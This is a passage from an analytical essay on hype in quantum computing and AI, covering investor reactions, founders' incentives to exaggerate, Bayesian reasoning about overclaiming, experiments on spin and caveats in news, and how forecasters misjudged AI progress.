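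All 24 participants worked in the United Arab Emirates, and the researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts. The discussions are therefore good evidence of the reasons physicists give for exaggerating, but not of how many do it. Blaming the funding system is also a convenient excuse, as Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues recognise. Still, people have little reason to admit falsely to something that makes them look bad.

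### Share prices and timelines

Share prices can rise or fall within hours when investors' expectations change. On 7 January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told analysts that "very useful" quantum computers were probably about twenty years away. This was his own estimate, and he reported no failed experiment. The next day Rigetti's shares fell 45 per cent and those of D-Wave, IonQ and Quantum Computing Inc. fell about 40 per cent (Moretti, 2025, *Quantum stocks plunge after Nvidia’s CEO says the tech is decades from*). Cyprus Mail's *Quantum computing stocks take a hit as Nvidia CEO predicts long road* (2025) put the expected loss in market value at more than $5 billion.

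The date matters because investors pay less for profits that arrive later. An investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year will pay about 9 per cent less for a profit delayed by a year, and 38 per cent less for one delayed by five. The fall in January was therefore about as large as a five-year delay would justify. A company that convinces investors its machine will be ready a year sooner can likewise raise its value by about a tenth, and nobody can prove the date wrong until it has passed.

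The fall undid only part of the earlier rise. Axios' *Quantum computing stock bubble pops after Nvidia CEO warning* (2025) reported that Rigetti's shares had gained more than 1,800 per cent in a year, so after losing 45 per cent they were still worth about ten times their price a year earlier. A company that sells new shares near a peak keeps the money when the price drops. Dyos' *Quantum-computing stocks fall again as Jensen Huang and other CEOs temper expectations* (2025) reported another fall that March.

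### Governments as shareholders

On 21 May 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced letters of intent to give nine quantum companies a total of $2.013 billion in exchange for a minority stake in each. FedScoop says the stakes were meant to improve the return for taxpayers. D-Wave's shares rose more than 20 per cent on the news, according to daily.dev's *US government takes $2 billion equity stake in nine quantum computing firms*. On 8 September the department signed final awards with five companies, worth up to $775 million, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*.

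Governments have their own reasons to pay before they see proof. Ezratty (2022), in *Mitigating the quantum hype*, argues that they feed the hype with large national programmes, partly because they fear that another country will overpower them. A government that owns shares in a company also has a conflict of interest. If it plans to sell them soon, it gains from a high price, whether progress or publicity caused it, and has less reason to draw attention to the company's failures. It has more reason to want the truth about the company if it keeps the shares for many years.

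Paying in stages reduces the reward for exaggeration. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, but that about half the cash depends on milestones. Suppose that half of the founder's extra $6 million also depended on a milestone that she would miss. With a $15 million penalty after three years, she could then expect to make more money by being honest if the chance of exposure was above 35 per cent, instead of 69 per cent.

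This works only if the milestones are demanding, and outsiders cannot judge whether they are. eWeek's *US Puts Up to $300M Into Three Quantum Architectures* found that the public descriptions of the awards to PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti deal mainly with supporting equipment and manufacturing, though the contracts may contain unpublished performance targets. The Department of Commerce (2026) mentioned qubit counts and error rates in its announcement of D-Wave's award but gave no figures.

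### AI companies' need for money

AI companies need far more money than quantum companies do. Private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times as much as in 2013, according to figures cited in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024). Thais argues that when investors offer plenty of money but expect quick returns, researchers have a reason to exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is and to play down doubts about its safety and reliability.

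The Leiden Declaration warned governments about this kind of incentive, but the incentive alone is no reason to think a particular claim is false. Suppose 30 per cent of claims of some kind are true, and companies would make them whether or not they were true. Hearing such a claim then gives an outsider no new information, so the chance that it is true stays at 30 per cent.

Thais also treated as hype the claims that language models could reason, because good results on some tests did not carry over to others. Two years later, language models were solving famous mathematical problems. AI companies had a financial reason to praise their models' reasoning in both years, so no one could have judged how good the models were from that motive alone.

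### What makes exaggeration costly

Securities law makes listed companies more careful in some of their statements. NNWire's *D-Wave Quantum Inc. (NYSE* (2026) records that when D-Wave announced its letter of intent, it warned that the deal might fall through, that it might miss the milestones for payment and that the new shares would dilute existing holdings. Companies include such warnings partly because American law gives some protection to forecasts that carry them. False statements about the present get no such protection, so the law discourages companies from overstating what their machines can do now more than from overstating what they will do later.

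American fraud law covers what private companies tell investors, as the SEC's case against Saniger shows, although these companies escape much of the regular reporting required of listed ones. One of the quantum physicists thought the SEC had no authority over private companies, so they could show investors "the wildest PowerPoints". A founder who makes the same mistake will underestimate the penalty for exaggerating.

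People who expect to need the same funders again have more to lose if their exaggeration is exposed. If exposure would also cost the founder $20 million from later funding rounds, her penalty rises from $15 million to $35 million, and honesty becomes slightly more profitable on average even when the chance of exposure is only 30 per cent. A founder who plans to sell the company after one round does not face this extra loss.

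Competitors have the expertise to find errors and a reason to publicise them. IBM disputed Google's 10,000-year estimate before the paper was officially published, and the head of Google DeepMind mocked OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems within days. But competitors are less likely to attack promises they also make. Huang's remark brought down four quantum companies' shares together, so each company benefits when investors believe the others' optimistic timelines.

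Outside scrutiny may help too. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, checked whether press officers changed their habits after Sumner and colleagues published a widely discussed study in December 2014. In the first half of 2014, 28 per cent of the press releases they examined claimed a cause when the research had found only a correlation. A year later the figure was 13 per cent. The study may not have caused the fall, because the figure for 2011 was about 19 per cent and 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. Bratton and colleagues believe that most such overstatements are unintentional, in which case pointing them out could reduce them even without a penalty.

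Garud, Schildt and Lant (2014) argued in *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* that the expectations founders raise to win support can later cost them that support if the venture falls short. Ezratty fears that the same could happen to a whole field, as it did to AI when funders lost patience in the early 1970s and again around 1990. He thinks hype is useful while it attracts money and talent and progress keeps up, but harmful when researchers and companies fail to deliver for too long.

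The threat of such a collapse does little to deter any one company from exaggerating, because all of them share the loss. If the founder's exaggeration eventually costs her field $50 million in funding, spread evenly over 50 companies, her own company loses $1 million, much less than the $6 million she gained. The other 49 lose the rest, even if they never exaggerated.

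## How overclaiming changes what people believe about progress

A founder who exaggerates also damages the credibility of honest competitors, because outsiders often cannot tell them apart. Overclaiming leads some outsiders to believe in a capability a technology lacks and others to dismiss one it has. Even people who weigh the evidence correctly can make the second mistake. Nate's investors made the first mistake if the charges against its founder are true. Anyone who concluded from OpenAI's false claim about ten Erdős problems that its models were nowhere near solving one made the second, because a model solved a famous one seven months later.

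### How false announcements discredit true ones

Suppose a laboratory succeeds in one attempt out of ten. It announces every success, but also announces 30 per cent of its failures as if they had succeeded. In 100 attempts it will make 10 true announcements and 27 false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

chance that an announcement is true = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27%

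If the laboratory announced only 2 per cent of its failures as successes, the chance that an announced success was real would be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or 85 per cent. It would have achieved the same amount in either case. But an outsider who knows that it announces 30 per cent of its failures as successes should doubt every announcement, and will then dismiss all ten of its real successes.

Overclaiming also harms careful laboratories. If outsiders can't tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, they have to judge both by their combined record of about 49 announcements, of which 20 are true. They should therefore give any announcement a 41 per cent chance of being true. The careful laboratory's announcements deserve 85 per cent, while the careless laboratory's get more credence than they deserve.

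Sensible doubt can also become outdated. Suppose the careless laboratory improves until half its attempts succeed, but still announces 30 per cent of its failures as successes. Now 77 per cent of its announcements are true, and an outsider who keeps rejecting them will be wrong about three times in four.

An independent check undoes much of the damage. If the check passes every true claim and one in twenty false ones, 88 per cent of the original laboratory's claims that pass will be true. Mathematicians who distrusted OpenAI could still accept its Navier–Stokes proof because Lean had checked it. Claims about new materials or topological qubits have no such quick test, so the reputation of whoever announces them matters more.

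All these figures are invented and based on the assumption that people know how often laboratories exaggerate. Most newspaper readers don't know this, and experiments suggest they are more likely to believe too much.

### Experiments on readers

The clearest evidence comes from health news. For Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, 900 members of an online community for patients and carers each read one news story about a drug. Half read a published story that exaggerated the drug's benefits, and half read a version that the researchers had toned down. Everyone then rated how likely the drug was to help patients, from 0 to 10:

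| Type of research in the story | Exaggerated version | Toned-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory research | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The differences are large, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. However, the researchers chose heavily exaggerated stories. They also added warnings when they removed the exaggeration, so the trials can't show which change mattered more. Only 900 of the 80,763 people they invited took part, and most of the participants were women over 50. Even the toned-down stories may have left readers too hopeful. Those about animal and laboratory research carried a standard warning that fewer than 1 per cent of drugs tested that way win approval for patients, but the average rating was still above the middle of the scale.

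*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested how caveats affect readers. In the first experiment, people read nine short science stories. Some stories had no caveat, some had a general one about the need for more research, and some also explained what the study might have missed. Of the 164 participants, 83 rated how confident the researchers seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. A general caveat lowered the rating by about 14 points (0.90 standard deviations) and a specific one by about 19 (1.18 standard deviations). The other 81 rated how interesting the stories were, and the caveats made no detectable difference. In a later experiment with a mock newsroom, caveats did not affect which press releases journalism students wanted to publish.

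Writers therefore seem able to add a caveat without boring readers. They may still reach fewer people, because social media users share posts about scientific findings less often when the wording is more uncertain.

Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that had no bearing on the claim. One story claimed that testosterone reduces empathy, and its "caveat" was that the hormone had also increased activity in a part of the brain that recognises faces. Such caveats still lowered the scientists' apparent confidence by about 6 points, but the same material had no such effect when it was introduced as an exciting development. Readers were responding partly to the word "caveat" itself. If they treat criticism in the same way, an irrelevant objection in a sceptical tone could make them doubt a true claim. The experiment did not test that, and it measured how confident the scientists seemed rather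 than what readers themselves believed.

Readers benefit from caution only if journalists pass it on. In a randomised trial, Adams and colleagues suggested more accurate wording for some press releases. News headlines matched the strength of the evidence 56 per cent of the time when the researchers had suggested changes and 52 per cent when they had not. When the press release's final headline was accurate, 60 per cent of news headlines were too, compared with 32 per cent when it was not. This second comparison shows only a correlation, because press offices chose whether to accept the suggestions.

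None of these experiments used claims about AI or quantum computers. Exaggerated news may mislead people less about chatbots than about quantum computers, because people can test what they read about a chatbot by trying one, at least for ordinary tasks, while almost nobody can try a quantum computer.

### What the public expects from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, made up of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May.

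In one question, the panel forecast when an AI model would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The panel also rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

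So the public expected slower progress than the specialists did, and changed its mind less during months of rapid advances. This could be the second mistake, with people discounting the real news because they had heard so many inflated claims. But they may not have followed the news, or may have based their opinions on older, weaker chatbots. The researchers did not vary what people had read beforehand, so we can't use the answers to tell these explanations apart. An experimenter could test the effect of inflated claims by showing randomly chosen people a false AI announcement and its correction, then measuring how readily they believed a true one.

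Opinions about whether AI is beneficial are even weaker evidence of what people think it can do, since someone may be pessimistic about AI because they expect it to be very capable. Only 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters.

People who follow AI closely can also misjudge how much others think about it. In a survey at the start of 2025, the median participant predicted that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The real figure was about 0.6 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

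### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasts are a better test of misjudgement than opinions, because they have dates and somebody can score them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They included four AI benchmarks, and these are the probabilities that the forecasters had given to what happened:

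| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. That figure exaggerates their error, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four results. The superforecasters made something closer to one big misjudgement than four separate ones.

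The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. The forecasters were therefore not sceptical of new technology in general. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the existing trend.

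Forecasters who were already excited about AI predicted benchmark scores more accurately than revenue. The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed had 421 participants, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 40.7 per cent. They were slightly too optimistic about a programming test and too pessimistic about a hacking test, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model reached 82 per cent. Their largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year by December, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion.

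A forecast about mathematics shows how distrust of companies can mislead people. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and might do it within a year or a year and a half. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert surveyed that summer put the chance of AI solving one of these problems, or substantially helping to, at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Members who gave high estimates often cited Hassabis, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored or dismissed company statements. One expert relied instead on the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

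OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about twenty months after Hassabis spoke. He was wrong about his own company's schedule but nearly right about when AI would produce such a proof. The president of the institute that offers the prizes was much further off, so anyone who trusted independent authorities over executives would have chosen the less accurate forecast in this case.

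The estimates were also low because LEAP's rules count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, at least two years after publication. For this reason Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, put the chance at only 2 per cent by 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he said that his estimate of 40 per cent by 2030 depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. The Navier–Stokes proof cannot count before September 2028, so the panel hasn't yet been wrong under its own rules, but its median of 20 per cent by 2030 looks much too low.

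Other forecasts have gone out of date within weeks. The research organisation METR measures how long a person would need for the longest software tasks that a model can usually complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about 24 hours, up from about five. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, more than half the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year, though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. In May, LEAP's experts were still forecasting a similar measure, the length of tasks that a model can complete four times out of five, when METR published a result of just over three hours. Their median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours.

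Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI speeds up its own development and far surpasses people during that year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's figures for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months. By November they were more worried that the pace they had predicted was too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Those estimates were uncertain, since METR thought that progress at Anthropic might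 be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18. Progress was unusually fast in this period, which favours optimists, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. But the order of the groups still matters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had noted that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about superintelligence. The leaders had the strongest reason to exaggerate,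 but they could also see models that nobody outside had used. People who discounted the leaders' claims because of that incentive also lost the benefit of their inside knowledge.

Fewer of the promises made about quantum computing can be checked, because many of the important ones have not reached their dates. Microsoft expects a scalable machine by 2029, and DARPA is asking whether anyone can build a useful one by 2033. Experts have already erred in both directions. Google's 10,000-year estimate greatly overstated Sycamore's lead over classical computers. But estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen so much since 2019 that anyone who relied on the old figure would have underestimated the threat.

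### The slowdown that didn't happen

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a long build-up. Many commentators were disappointed, and some took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing. Commentators had made similar predictions a year earlier. In 2024, Widder and Hicks wrote in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* that language models' confident errors had no clear fix, and they repeated a question from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, "Where is all the revenue?"

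The benchmarks for 2025 show no slowdown. In Epoch AI's figures, the best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5 to 72.6 per cent during the year, and the best on Cybench, the hacking test, from 35 to 82. The leading companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold. The Navier–Stokes proof and the other mathematical results followed in 2026. Sceptics had a poor case that the models had stopped improving, though they could still argue that benchmarks are a poor measure of usefulness and that revenue doesn't show whether the companies make a profit.

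GPT-5 seemed disappointing mainly in comparison with its publicity. A model can be clearly better than the last one and still fall short of what its makers led people to expect. Anyone who judges progress by that shortfall will think the technology has reached a limit, when the problem was an exaggerated promise. Companies that complain about being underestimated are therefore partly responsible for it.

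### What is wrong with hype?

If hype does harm by giving people false beliefs, the natural remedy is to explain technology better. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) takes this view of the problem. It adopts a definition of AI hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and argues that describing software in human terms helps create the false impressions. *Research as Resistance* (2025) suggests that researchers separate "AI" into its component technologies and give them plainer names, which would make both their flaws and their successes easier to discuss.

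The experiments on readers support part of this, since wording clearly changed what people thought. But knowing how a technology works did not protect forecasters from the second mistake, since AI experts underestimated AI. A plain name can also mislead as badly as a grand one. Some LEAP members gave low odds of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem because they thought "pattern matching" could not supply the creativity required. Whether or not that description is fair, it led to a bad forecast. Teaching people to doubt announcements would also do little good by itself if they respond to a warning's tone more than its content, as they did in the experiment with nonsense caveats. They would learn more from seeing which earlier claims came true and what current models can do.

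Another objection is that hype destroys trust. Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues cite several scholars who fear that inflated promises erode public confidence in science. They also cite Timothy Caulfield and Celeste Condit, who reply that the evidence does not consistently show harm because audiences are not always influenced. The Bayes example shows how trust could fall, and this may have happened to the LEAP members who dismissed company statements, although nobody established that earlier overclaims caused their distrust. Meanwhile, customers were paying AI companies far more than even enthusiasts expected, so any loss of trust did not stop people from using the products. People should trust a laboratory less after it announces its failures as successes, but distrust does harm when they extend it just as much to careful laboratories or to claims that others have checked.

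Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, reject the emphasis on accuracy. They argue that hype is a problem because it entrenches AI by concentrating money and power in the industry, spreading the technology quickly through other sectors and leaving the public little say over its direction. In their view, a true claim can do as much damage as a false one if it persuades people that they have no choice. Instead of literacy, they therefore recommend contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who promote the hype and organising people to pursue other uses of AI, or fewer uses.

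Widder and Hicks give examples of how this might work. They write that American plans to close polluting coal power stations had slowed by 40 per cent, with politicians and lobbyists citing the need to win an "AI war", and that Microsoft's emissions in 2023 were 30 per cent higher than in 2020. A company that has rebuilt its systems around a product also finds the product hard to remove, even if it doesn't work well. None of this depends on whether the bubble was deflating, so their poor forecast doesn't undermine their argument about lasting effects. But the examples don't show how much of the building was due to hype and how much to customers who found AI useful.

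Green and co-authors are right that the accuracy of claims about a technology does not determine who should control it. "AI will transform medicine" could be true while "hospitals have no choice but to buy it" is false, and correcting technical errors does not refute the second claim. But if campaigners follow their remedy and undermine the companies' legitimacy without asking whether a claim is true, they will encourage people to dismiss real capabilities along with invented ones. Gebru and Bender's essay ran this risk shortly before AI's largest mathematical results. Dismissing real capabilities would also hurt the campaigners' cause, because unions negotiating over automation and governments regulating it need to know what AI can do. The industry's concentration of power is also more worrying if its claims are largely true.

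Some scholars defend hype because, as the sociologists of expectations argued, new fields need shared expectations to form. Soto-Sanfiel and colleagues cite Tara Roberson, who considers hype an effective way to get people involved in science and to advance discussion of what is feasible. One of the quantum physicists they interviewed credited companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google with pushing the whole field forward. He said the field had so much money because these companies liked the research and had reached milestones, which they publicised heavily.

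That money paid for real advances, including the error correction on Google's Willow chip. But the physicist's account does not show that the companies had to exaggerate to attract it, and the experiments with caveats suggest that people can stay interested in a carefully qualified claim. Shared expectations also helped token sales raise billions of dollars, but many of the projects produced little. A field can agree on a goal without anyone pretending to have reached it. For example, DARPA's 2033 target gives quantum companies a common deadline without predicting which of them will meet it.
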